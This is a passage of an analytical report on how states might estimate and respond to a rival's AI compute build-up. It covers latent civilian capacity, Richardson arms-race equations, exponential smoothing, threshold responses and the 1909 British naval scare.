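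The US government has used the Act on AI companies, though not to obtain data centres. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in an order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday of that week and chosen to designate the company a supply-chain risk instead.

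In April 2026 Trump issued five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act to support energy and the grid. One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, concerns "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a post on a local news blog, takes this to include data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes this determination as a catch-all for energy projects and finds no clear source of funding for any of the five. Even if the determination does cover data centres, it helps builders and gives the government no computing time.

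Planners also can't be sure the Act's powers will be available, because most were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Trump invoked the Act again for oil on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least the financing powers seem to have remained available. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in declared emergencies. During any lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

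### Who builds in China

Chinese state telecoms companies, private technology firms and local governments all build data centres, for different reasons. The telecoms companies carry out national policy, such as the 2 trillion yuan plan. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance need capacity for their own products and customers. Beijing supports private demand with an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and with vouchers that subsidise computing time, according to RAND. Whether a data centre's customers are commercial is one of the better clues to its builder's purpose, but the vouchers make this clue less reliable because customers spending public money look commercial from outside.

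Local officials in China have career reasons to build computing centres. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) turning an undeveloped island into a computing park by 2030, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by the Vietnamese outlet Znews. Tang Dajie, a researcher at the China Enterprise Research Institute, told the newspaper that technology companies lead construction in the United States, whereas local authorities propose many of the Chinese projects. Performance targets push those authorities towards whatever is fashionable, currently AI.

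Some of these projects are also small. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre with 15,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). That is probably 7,500 to 15,000 H100e, depending on the numerical precision the figure is based on, or at most 2% of State B's block.

Shatian's island is therefore better evidence of what earns officials promotion in Guangdong than of what Beijing wants from AI. But the three groups often work together. Tencent and China Telecom both back a 60 billion yuan park in Yangzhou, and the national network for pooling compute could eventually connect sites regardless of who built them. An analyst estimating what compute Beijing could use in a crisis can't count only the state telecoms companies' sites.

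### Latent capacity

Compute in civilian use that a state could turn to strategic use is called *latent capacity*. To estimate it, multiply the stock by the share that the state could divert, then discount for delay:

latent capacity = stock × share diverted × (1 − delay ÷ length of the contest)

Under this discount, chips that become available halfway through a contest count for half. If a state diverts chips in stages, the analyst discounts each stage separately and adds the results.

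Suppose, hypothetically, that a country's firms own 10 million H100e, and the government could divert 20% within three months and a total of 50% within a year. The government would gain 2 million H100e after three months and another 3 million after twelve, if each batch becomes available at the end of its period.

| Length of the contest | From the first 2 million | From the next 3 million | Latent capacity, million H100e |
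|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

Depending on how long the contest lasts, 10 million privately owned chips can count as none or as more than 4 million. An official who expects an AI breakthrough to settle the contest within months should give little weight to civilian data centres, whether the rival's or their own country's, but these matter a great deal in a long contest.

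The formula can also be used to compare diversion with new construction. In a two-year contest, a block of 0.9 million H100e that takes 18 months to build is worth about 0.23 million. If the government prepared another 5% of the existing stock for diversion within three months rather than twelve, it would gain about 0.19 million, almost as much as it would from the block, which would cost nearly $70 billion. The block has the advantage in peacetime because it adds to the country's total compute, whereas diversion takes chips from other users.

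Whoever is using privately owned compute usually has a contract for it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a government that took over their clouds could stop the country's best models from running. An unwilling company could also go to court, where judges can sometimes issue a temporary order within days. Colossus 1 suggests that an entire site can change users when the owner agrees, so a government has good reason to negotiate terms before a crisis.

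The need to secure commercial data centers could delay their diversion to government use longer than the law does. IFP, an American think tank, argues that companies that invest enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risk falling behind competitors that don't. If so, most commercial sites will lack that protection when the government needs them. The government could run logistics software there at once, but if it moved weapons design in before securing the buildings, the rival might steal the results.

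What the diverted chips can do depends on how they are networked. A large training run needs chips with very fast links between them, while copies of a finished model can run at many separate sites. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Two million H100e spread over hundreds of smaller buildings could run many AI agents but might be less useful than that campus for training a new model.

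The owners would also lose revenue. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity rose from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. That is very roughly $15,000 per H100e for the year. At that rate, diverting 2 million H100e for a year would cost the owners about $30 billion in rent, not counting losses to the customers they turned away. A government might pay this in a war, but is unlikely to do so in response to an ambiguous block.

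### Responding twice and counting everything

Private ownership makes it easy for a state to respond twice to the same build-up, once through its firms and once through its government. Suppose State B brings 0.9 million H100e into use, and State A's firms, afraid of losing customers, order an extra 0.7 million. State A's government then needs only another 0.2 million to match State B's addition. If it overlooks the firms' orders and orders 0.9 million itself, State A adds 1.6 million in all. If State B's firms and government then react in the same proportion, they will add about 2.8 million, even though both governments meant only to keep level.

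Construction counts as a response only if the government had not expected it. If State A's forecast already included 0.5 million of the 0.7 million, only 0.2 million is a response to State B, and the remaining gap is 0.7 million. Subtracting the whole 0.7 million from the gap would count the expected 0.5 million twice, once in the forecast and again as a response to State B.

The firms' plans are also hard to add up, because developers may propose the same data centre to several utilities before choosing a site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has warned that this inflates forecasts of electricity demand. A government that relied on connection requests could count the same project several times and wrongly conclude that its firms had matched the rival. The capacity they have under construction is a better measure.

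When chips are scarce, government orders may add little to a country's total compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. If the government buys 0.9 million H100-equivalents that the country's firms would otherwise have bought, the national total stays the same.

The other common error is to treat all of a rival's civilian compute as military. With the shares in the earlier example, 10 million privately owned H100e count as 1.5 million in a one-year contest, so counting all of them overstates the threat almost sevenfold. A new commercial data centre with 0.9 million H100e adds only 0.14 million. The shares are guesses, but if the government could divert between 10% and 40% within three months, the one-year figure would still be only 0.75 to 3 million.

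Governments are particularly likely to make this mistake about the other side. Suppose two countries each have 10 million H100e in private hands. If each treats its own firms as ordinary businesses and the other's as an arm of the state, each will think it faces 10 million military chips and has none of its own. Using the same formula for both would remove most of the alarm. The share of private compute counted can still differ between countries, since Beijing can probably redirect a state telecoms company more easily than Washington can redirect Meta, but State A should be able to explain the difference.

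American firms are making more of their compute look available to their government. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes hyperscalers and laboratories seeking defence contracts and presenting themselves as supporters of their government's aims, a trend she calls "patriotic tech". She expects it to add to distrust between countries. A Chinese analyst who reads these companies' announcements has some reason to raise the estimate of how much compute Washington could divert.

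### A reserve owned by the state

A government could avoid depending on private firms by owning some compute. Joel Dodge proposes that the US government use the Defense Production Act to buy chips for a public cloud, with priority over other buyers if necessary. He argues that AI chips probably qualify as essential to national defence, and cites private clouds' vulnerability to attack as one possible justification. Supporters of a public cloud also expect it to increase competition in a concentrated industry and help public-interest research.

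Publicly owned compute appeals to a government worried about a rival because it is available quickly. A secured public site with a million H100e provides all of that capacity from the first day. In the earlier example, a country would need almost 7 million privately owned H100e to have the same capacity in a one-year contest. The government could also choose the site's security and network in advance, and write contracts that let it remove researchers from the machines in an emergency.

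But a million H100e would cost about $75 billion, a hundred times the cap on the DPA fund. A reserve small enough for that fund to buy would help university researchers but do almost nothing to match State B. The reserve would also become outdated quickly. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a government that waited three years could buy more than twice as much compute for the same money. Dodge concedes that public purchases of scarce chips could displace important private uses in the short term.

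The government could get some of the same benefits without owning the chips. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would help with power and permits for very large AI clusters and require strong security in return. This would deal with one of the main obstacles to diversion while private customers paid for most of the capacity. The DPA also allows voluntary agreements with industry, and these could settle in advance which sites the government would use and what it would pay. The government would still have to trust companies to honour those terms in a crisis, so a small reserve makes sense for work that can't wait or can't safely run on a commercial site.

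A large reserve would be harder to justify, partly because a half-empty, secured public site would look military to State B, like Jervis's transport links with no commercial value. Letting outside researchers use the reserve in peacetime would give State B a more innocent explanation for the site and earn State A some return on its money.

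## Smoothing the response to irregular growth

The simplest way for State A to respond to State B is to match it. When State B brings 0.9 million H100e into use, State A orders 0.9 million. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives a historical example of such a rule, Britain's policy before the First World War of having a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Matching is easy to explain, but when State B builds irregularly, State A copies the irregularity as well as the pace, and State B may then react to what State A builds.

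### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. If x is State A's level of arms and y is State B's, his model of an arms race is

dx/dt = ky − mx + g

dy/dt = lx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. In State A's equation, ky is its reaction to State B's arms. The term mx is fatigue, the strain of paying for the arms State A already has, and g is grievance, which would make State A arm even if State B had none. State B's equation has the same three parts. Richardson measured arms by military spending, so the natural choice for x and y is the amount of compute each side adds per quarter.

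State A's level stops changing when dx/dt is zero, at x = (k/m)y + g/m. The ratio k/m is State A's *gain*, the extra amount it ends up building for each extra unit that State B builds. State B's gain is l/n.

Suppose State B adds one extra unit. State A responds with k/m units, State B responds to that with (k/m)(l/n) units, and so on. Each round multiplies the extra building by the product of the two gains, k/m and l/n. Building settles if this product is below one and grows without limit if it is above one. One side can therefore overreact without starting a runaway race, provided the other's gain is low enough. For example, gains of 1.2 and 0.7 have a product of 0.84, so building settles. Raising the second gain to 0.9 brings the product to 1.08, and building grows without limit.

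Even a race that settles can be expensive. In a hypothetical case, each side would add 60,000 H100e a quarter if it had no rival. Both sides settle at 120,000 a quarter with gains of 0.5, 300,000 with gains of 0.8, and 1.2 million with gains of 0.95.

A third country makes stability harder to achieve. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable alone. If each has a gain of 0.6 towards each of the others, the product of the gains for any pair is only 0.36. But one extra unit built by any of the three leads the other two to build 1.2 units between them, so the race escalates without limit.

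### Models in which states choose

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), James Fearon treats this as a serious defect, because states in these models react automatically and never decide how much to build or whether to attack. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas do include choices, but they leave out the build-up of arms and the option of using them.

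Other theorists had already replaced the automatic reaction with a government that divides its income between consumption and weapons. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, report that two such governments can reach a stable level of arms if they are short-sighted. Stability is in doubt if they instead predict the rival's future arsenal from its current rate of change and buy weapons to meet that prediction. An official who sees one block and projects that growth over the next year is making this kind of prediction.

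Planning further ahead can hurt both sides even when their forecasts are sound. Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009), in *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, used real budget data to model the arms race between Israel and Syria. They compared governments that plan one five-year period at a time with those that plan for the whole future. Over 25 years, Israel's welfare score was 37.5 and Syria's 10.3 if both planned one period at a time, but 31.1 and 7.9 if both planned for the whole future. Each still did better by planning for the whole future, whatever the other did.

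This happens because a weapon provides security for many years, so a government that looks ahead has more reason to buy it. Its rival reasons the same way, so both buy more and the balance between them hardly changes. The trap is less likely when weapons wear out quickly. AI chips lose value fast as better ones appear, so the trap should be weaker for compute than for submarines.

In Fearon's own model, two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's is high enough. Two equal states stop building at the first level where neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms, each side stops at three units, because a fourth would give it an advantage of only 1.33 to 1. If 1.1 times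 is enough, each side builds 11 units.

A unit in this model is whatever a state can build before its rival can observe the work and respond. Better observation therefore lets both sides stop sooner. Under this model, a state might also sensibly leave a block unanswered. Suppose State A and State B each have 6 million H100e, and State B adds a block of 0.9 million. State B then has 1.15 times as much compute as State A. If a decisive advantage takes 1.5 times as much, State A has time to see whether more blocks follow.

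Fearon's results also show that a state can be too patient. Between equal states, the arms race itself isn't dangerous, but a state with few arms that fails to join it will be attacked. An agreement to stay below the stable level of arms cannot hold, since a state that keeps it while its rival cheats may not survive to retaliate. This applies to compute only if a lead would let State B disarm or coerce State A. Otherwise, a country that falls behind in data centres survives and can resume building the following year.

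In Fearon's later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war. Arming by one side leads the other to arm more, even when neither doubts the other's aims. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gains less from peace, so its rival needs more arms to deter it from attacking. This effect should be weaker for compute, because income from a data centre's customers lowers the cost of staying at peace.

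### What one misread block costs

Suppose State A mistakes State B's yearly block of 0.9 million H100e for a new quarterly pace. If the true quarterly average is still 0.3 million, State A has overestimated it by 0.6 million.

With a gain of 0.8, State A orders an extra 0.48 million H100e. State B sees the new construction and, with the same gain, orders an extra 0.38 million. State A answers with 0.31 million, and the exchange continues in ever smaller steps. The total is

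0.6 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.4 million H100e,

of which State A builds about 1.3 million and State B about 1.1 million. With gains of 0.5, the total is only 0.6 million. A modest increase in how strongly each side reacts therefore quadruples the cost of the same mistake. At a gain of 0.9, the cost rises to 5.4 million.

These totals assume that State A acts on its mistake for only one quarter and that neither side cancels an order. The second assumption matters because the three quiet quarters, at 0.1 million each, are each 0.2 million below the average and together offset the 0.6 million exactly. If State A cut its orders in quiet quarters as readily as it raised them after a block, it would build erratically but no more than it should over the year.

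State A can raise its orders more easily than it can cut them. By the time a quiet quarter arrives, it may have signed contracts and poured concrete, and an official who proposes a cut will take the blame if another block appears. Under plain matching, State A therefore overbuilds after every block, so State B's irregular timing alone can drive a race, even though its average pace never changes.

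### Responding to a running average

Smoothing means responding to a running average of State B's growth instead of to its latest block. A common method, exponential smoothing, updates the estimate each quarter:

new estimate = a × latest addition + (1 − a) × old estimate

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 1, State A considers only the latest quarter, which is plain matching. At 0.25, the latest quarter counts for 25% of the estimate, the one before for 19%, the one before that for 14%, and so on. With an estimate that starts at the true average of 0.3 million, State B's additions over two years produce these results:

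| Quarter | State B adds (million H100e) | State A's estimate of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The smoothed estimate stays between 0.18 and 0.38 million while the raw additions swing from 0.1 to 0.9 million. Smoothing therefore protects State A even if it never cuts its orders. Suppose it orders extra compute whenever the figure it uses, raw or smoothed, is above 0.3 million. Over the two years, the raw additions exceed 0.3 million by a total of 1.2 million, which at a gain of 0.8 leads the two sides to build an extra 4.8 million H100e. The smoothed estimate exceeds 0.3 million by only about 0.15 million in total, which leads them to build about 0.6 million extra.

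A plain average of the last four quarters would do even better here because it would always equal 0.3 million, but only if State B opens exactly one block a year. If a block came one quarter early, two would fall within the same four quarters, and the average would jump to 0.5 million until the older one left the window. Exponential smoothing has no fixed window, so it handles unevenly spaced blocks better.

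Smoothing slows the response to real change. Suppose State B starts to open a block every quarter, so that its pace rises permanently from 0.3 to 0.9 million. State A's estimate rises to 0.45 million after one quarter, 0.56 million after two and 0.65 million after three. By then it reflects 58% of the increase, and it takes eight quarters to reflect 90%.

During that time, State A plans for less than State B is building. If State A means to match the pace in full, the shortfalls add up to 1.8 million H100e, or two of State B's blocks. The estimate eventually catches up with State B's pace, but State A will still be 1.8 million H100e behind in total unless it places a separate order for the difference.

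Smoothing also cannot stabilise a race in which the product of the gains is above one. It only slows the growth, because a lasting rise still feeds into the response eventually. If both sides have a gain of 1.1 and respond each quarter to the other's latest addition, their quarterly additions double in about seven quarters. If both smooth with a weight of 0.25, doubling takes about seven years, which may be long enough for one of them to reconsider its gain.

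### Choosing how quickly to react

A larger weight makes State A quicker to notice a lasting change and more easily misled by a single block. The table assumes that State B has a one-in-four chance of opening a block each quarter. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate while State B's true pace stays the same. The last column is the total shortfall after a lasting rise from 0.3 to 0.9 million.

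| Weight a | Typical error while the pace is steady (million H100e) | Quarters to close 90% of a lasting gap | Total shortfall (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 22 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1 (plain matching) | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |

The best weight depends on how often State B really changes its pace. Forecasting theory has a standard formula for it. Let q be the variance of the quarterly changes in the true pace, divided by the variance of the irregularity around it. The weight that makes the average squared error smallest is

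a = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

State B's additions have a standard deviation of about 0.35 million. If its true pace typically shifts by 0.1 million from one quarter to the next, q is 1/12 and the best weight is 0.25. The best weight rises to 0.43 if the pace typically shifts by 0.2 million, and falls to 0.13 if it shifts by only 0.05 million. State A can estimate both the standard deviation and the typical shift from State B's record, but a few years of quarterly data will give only rough estimates.

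The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful. If falling behind would harm State A more than overbuilding, it should plan for a figure somewhat above its estimate. Raising the weight would be a poor substitute, because it would also make State A cut further after quarters of slow growth.

Smoothing can add less to a rival's peak lead when new compute takes longer to build. Suppose both sides have 6 million H100e and add 0.3 million a quarter, and then State B's pace rises permanently to 0.9 million. If State A's orders take 18 months to come into use, State B's lead peaks at 46% under plain matching and 50% under smoothing with a weight of 0.25. Most of that lead comes from the construction time, which State A would face under any rule. If orders took only six months, smoothing would make more difference, raising the peak from 18% to 27%, but the lead would still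 be much smaller than with an 18-month delay.

A long lead time is therefore a poor reason to abandon smoothing, especially since State A cannot easily undo an order that takes 18 months to fill. The exception is when State A has so little margin that the extra four points would decide the contest, for example if it would lose once State B was 48% ahead.

*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) seems to count against any rule that slows a government's response. It proves that a race with a product of gains below one can still become unstable if both sides respond too late. Past a critical delay, building rises and falls in growing cycles. The paper also corrects a limit that Hill published in 1978, which was three times too generous.

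For two identical states, their formula gives a critical delay of π / (2m(1 + G)), where G is the gain and m is the fatigue rate from Richardson's equations. The rate m also measures how fast a state moves towards its target level. With a gain of 0.8, the critical delay is about five months if m is 0.5 per quarter and a little over two years if m is 0.1 per quarter. States that adjust gradually can therefore tolerate much longer delays, which is an argument for smoothing.

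In Faria and Martynyuk's model, the instability also depends on each side being late in noticing its own arms as well as its rival's. A government in that position keeps ordering because it hasn't yet counted its earlier orders. If each side knows its own position and only its information about the rival is late, the echoes arrive later but still shrink. A product of gains below one is then enough for stability, however long the delay. State A can avoid being late about its own position, so it should count the compute it has ordered but not yet received when it decides how much more to order.

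Smoothed estimates also lag when the whole market is growing. If State B's additions grew as fast as world sales of AI compute, about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate with a weight of 0.25 would always be about 38% below the latest quarter's additions. State A can correct most of this by smoothing State B's share of the world's new compute instead of the number of chips, then converting the share back into H100e with a forecast of the world total.

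### Using the pipeline to shorten the lag

State A can change its estimate before a data centre opens. Suppose satellite images show that State B will open four blocks next year instead of the usual one, and State A gives each an 80% chance of opening on time. In each quarter, State A should expect 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74 million H100e, in additions. If it smoothed completed additions instead, its estimate would reach that level only in the fifth quarter after the blocks began to open.

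State A can combine the two kinds of evidence by smoothing only the surprises:

new estimate = forecast + a × (latest addition − forecast)

State A bases its forecast on projects under construction and uses the running average to correct it when State B builds more or less than the images suggested. A block that opens on schedule does not change State A's response, because the forecast already includes it. If State A also added it to the running average, State A would respond to the same block twice.

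The weight given to a surprise should also depend on its cause. It should be well above 0.25 for a switch to a stronger chip, but near zero for a purchase made early to beat an export rule. Officials can use such judgements to justify whatever response they already wanted, so State A should write down the weight for each cause before the next block arrives.

### Whether states behave this way

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support for the model. Smith explains that this is weak evidence, because spending could grow in the same way if each country faced internal pressures, such as a military-industrial lobby, or if both sides were responding to a third party. A similar problem arises with compute. American and Chinese firms face much of the same demand for AI, so both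 could build more data centres even if neither side reacted to the other.

Later researchers estimated the equations directly. According to Smith, most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of a stable relationship between two rivals' military spending or capability. India and Pakistan's spending between 1962 and 1997 showed more sign of steady action and reaction than most rivals' did, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Results also change a good deal depending on how researchers measure spending and which other variables they include in the equation.

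In this literature, a state's arms in one year are usually a very strong predictor of its arms in the next. A government that deliberately smoothed its response by averaging its rival's growth would produce this pattern, but so would one whose budget changes slowly. Full-scale arms races may also be unusual. Fearon reports that large studies typically find only 20 to 30 involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War, though states often make smaller adjustments in response to each other.

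During the Cold War, American officials regularly justified increases in military spending by pointing to Soviet increases, but a growing number of studies cast doubt on whether the United States reacted significantly to Soviet spending. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) modelled the budget process, including public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They found that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this accounted for a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978.

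Nobody outside Moscow knew what the Soviet Union spent. Jacobsen (1986), in *Les dépenses militaires soviétiques ou le fardeau de la défense soviétique*, considered official Western estimates dubious and thought they revealed more about Western politics than about the Soviet Union. If both papers are right, the United States did react, but to an estimate that its own politics had helped to produce. Smoothing would not have solved that problem, because it averages out errors that go up one quarter and down the next but does not correct an estimate that is always too high.

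State A can't look up State B's gain, so it should test any plan against several values. When both states had a gain of 0.5, the misread block led to 0.6 million H100e of extra building, which State A might accept in exchange for a quick response. When both had a gain of 0.8, it led to 2.4 million. State A can also protect itself by lowering its own gain, even if State B's stays high. If State A's gain is 0.4 and State B's is 0.8, the same mistake leads to about 0.64 million.

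### When smoothing fails

Smoothing can leave State A wrong about State B's compute for a few quarters, which is dangerous if one block is large enough to decide the contest. In the winner-take-most example, a single block of 0.9 million H100e cut State A's share of the advantage from 50 points to about 20, yet a running average would treat that block as mostly noise. By Fearon's test, with both sides at 6 million H100e and a decisive ratio of 1.5, State B would need a block of 3 million for a decisive lead. Whether smoothing is safe therefore depends on how large a lead has to be before it matters.

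Plain matching would not protect State A in this case either. If State A's block takes 18 months to build, ordering it after State B's block opens is too late to prevent the harm. State A has to act on evidence from State B's construction site, and a fixed trigger suits that decision better than an average.

Smaller blocks may also become dangerous over time. Smith describes an argument by Brito and Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails when arms bring increasing returns, so that each addition is worth more than the one before. The leader then becomes more dominant, and there may be several stable outcomes instead of one. Compute could bring increasing returns if AI systems take over AI research. An irregularity that State A could once ignore might then put State B permanently ahead, and State A would need to shorten its lag well before that became possible.

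A rival can also exploit the lag. After three quiet quarters, State A's estimate in the example falls to 0.18 million H100e. If State B then opens a block in each of the next three quarters, it gains 2.7 million, while State A's estimates at the start of those quarters add up to only about 1.0 million. State B could arrange this by keeping finished chips in storage, or by completing several buildings before switching any on. Keeping the weight secret would do little to prevent this, since State B can work it out from State A's past orders.

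State B will be much more tempted to build if it can count on several quarters without a proper response. In Fearon's model, a state that wants conquest and faces one that wants only security has no reason to build if it is certain that the other will respond. If it is certain that the other won't, it builds and attacks. In five numerical examples, the security seeker was very likely to build, so the race ended at least 97% of the time with only the security seeker armed.

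State A can reduce the temptation by tracking State B's total compute as well as its growth rate. A few quarters of slow growth lower the running average, but State B still has the chips it already acquired. If State B's total lead approaches the level at which it would do real harm, State A should respond even if average growth is low.

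## Setting thresholds and contingent commitments

State A can use a running average to estimate how fast State B is building, but it still has to turn small changes in that estimate into orders. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.36 million H100e a quarter. With a gain of 0.8, State A should add about 0.05 million a quarter. If State A also builds in blocks of 0.9 million, it can't order an increase that small, because it is only about a twentieth of a block.

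Under a *threshold rule*, a state keeps its plan until a stated measure crosses a stated level, then makes one large change. Shops that pay a fixed charge for each delivery restock similarly. If State B outbuilds State A's plan by 0.1 million H100e a quarter, State A can wait until it is half a block behind and then add a whole block, which puts it half a block ahead. Ignoring construction time, State A is never more than about half a block from its target and needs only one extra block every nine quarters.

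Thresholds also keep small mistakes from setting off a cycle of reactions between the two sides. Below the threshold, State A's gain is zero, so State B has nothing to react to. The misread block that led to 2.4 million H100e of extra building in the earlier example would have led to none if it had stayed below the threshold. Above the threshold, State A reacts strongly, so a badly placed threshold can do more harm than a cautious average.

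### Placing the line

Suppose State A tracks State B's average quarterly additions over the last four quarters, which are normally 0.3 million H100e. The table shows three hypothetical cases, each starting just after State B opens a block. In the first, State B keeps to its schedule. In the second, it opens the next block a quarter early. In the third, it doubles everything it builds, to 0.2 million H100e in quiet quarters and 1.8 million in the fourth.

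| Quarter | Average on schedule | Average with an early block | Average with a doubled programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The early block doesn't set off a trigger at 0.55 million, but the doubled programme does in its fourth quarter. If the trigger were at 0.45 million, State A would mistake the early block for a faster pace. It can avoid that mistake by requiring two consecutive quarters above the trigger level, but then it can't act on the doubling until the fifth quarter.

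Requiring a second quarter also protects State A less than it seems to, because consecutive averages share three of their four quarters and the second reading mostly repeats the first. For example, a block that opens half a year early keeps the average at 0.5 million for two quarters and still sets off the lower trigger. If State B has a one-in-four chance of opening a block in any quarter, chance alone lifts the average above 0.45 million about once every three years. Requiring a second quarter lengthens that only to about four years. Chance lifts the average above 0.55 million about once every nine and a half years.

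The best trigger depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. With the figures from the earlier Bayes' rule example, two blocks in four quarters (an average of 0.5 million) put the probability that State B is hostile at 0.31, below State A's threshold of 0.4. Three blocks (an average of 0.7 million) put it at 0.57. A trigger at 0.55 million therefore has State A respond when the evidence justifies it. An official who fears a missed threat enough to set the threshold at 0.1 has little use for a trigger, because even one block a year puts the probability above that.

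State B may also have a trigger. If State A responds with one extra block, State A's four-quarter average rises from 0.3 million to 0.525 million for a year. That would set off a trigger at 0.45 million but not one at 0.55 million. If both states set low triggers, one early building could therefore start a race.

### How long to respond

Under the grim trigger in RAND's model of acceleration, a country punishes a single breach for ever. This can sustain restraint in the model because each country sees exactly what the other has done. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied breaches that nobody can see directly, using the example of a cartel whose members agree to hold down output but observe only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak.

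In their solution, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

A similar calculation sets the length of State A's response. Suppose State B would gain the value of three calendar quarters of mutual restraint by breaking a tacit understanding, and would lose the value of one for each quarter of racing. A breach triggers the response with probability 0.8, and honest building triggers it by chance with probability 0.05, so cheating raises the probability of a response by 0.75. To make cheating unprofitable, the response must last more than 3 / 0.75 = 4 quarters.

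A much longer response adds little deterrence and makes every false alarm more expensive. With a false alarm every nine and a half years, responses of four quarters would keep two peaceful states racing about 10% of the time, and responses of five years about a third of the time. Under a grim trigger they would race for ever after the first unlucky year. (State A can't unbuild a data centre, so ending a response means ordering no further extra blocks and letting the existing ones age.)

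State A should decide whether its trigger is meant to deter State B or only to protect itself. If the trigger is only for protection, State A should cancel the extra blocks as soon as it learns that State B merely opened a building early. If it is also meant to deter, State A should accept that explanation only with evidence that is hard to fake, such as State B opening no new block in the quarter when the early one was originally due. Otherwise, State B could explain away every breach, and the trigger would not deter it.

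Random timing is one of several things that can mislead a government. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) considers four complications: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. For compute, imperfect intelligence might mean not knowing whether the racks in a building are full. Control is a problem when a company or provincial government builds data centres that the national government never ordered. Responding to that construction punishes a national government that made no decision, and it can change later behaviour only if that government can restrain the builder.

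Downs and Rocke later simulated such contests in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. They tested seven strategies against three kinds of rival: one that copied the other side's last move, one that kept building regardless, and one that answered a reduction with a smaller reduction. Some punishment-based strategies could make a state build more than was in its interest. The simulation also included a bias in how states read each other. Downs and Rocke thought assuming a smaller bias would be historically naive, but found that a larger one made bargaining through actions almost impossible. State A therefore can't count on State B to read an extra block as a measured reply.

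### The British programme of 1909

Britain tried something close to a trigger in March 1909. It had long aimed to match the next two largest navies combined, and German law set a timetable for building ships, which made planning easier. From that timetable, the British expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts (the new all-big-gun battleships, plus similarly armed battle cruisers) by the spring of 1912.

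Seligmann (2010) uses Admiralty papers to show how that expectation broke down in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Gun turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the pace of German building seemed to depend on Krupp, the private firm that supplied most of the navy's heavy guns. Krupp had spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany would be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had estimated Britain's own maximum at six.

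Capacity alone did not cause a panic. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later told Parliament that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), part of the official record of debates, he added that there had been no sign then that Germany meant to build ahead of its timetable.

The sign came in October 1908, when a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that weren't due to be ordered until the following April. The British naval attaché confirmed it. In February 1909 a yard in Danzig refused entry to Trevor Dawson of the arms firm Vickers, but he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on the keel of a large battleship had begun. The Admiralty reasoned that ships started early would also be finished early, and now thought Germany could have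 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and perhaps 21.

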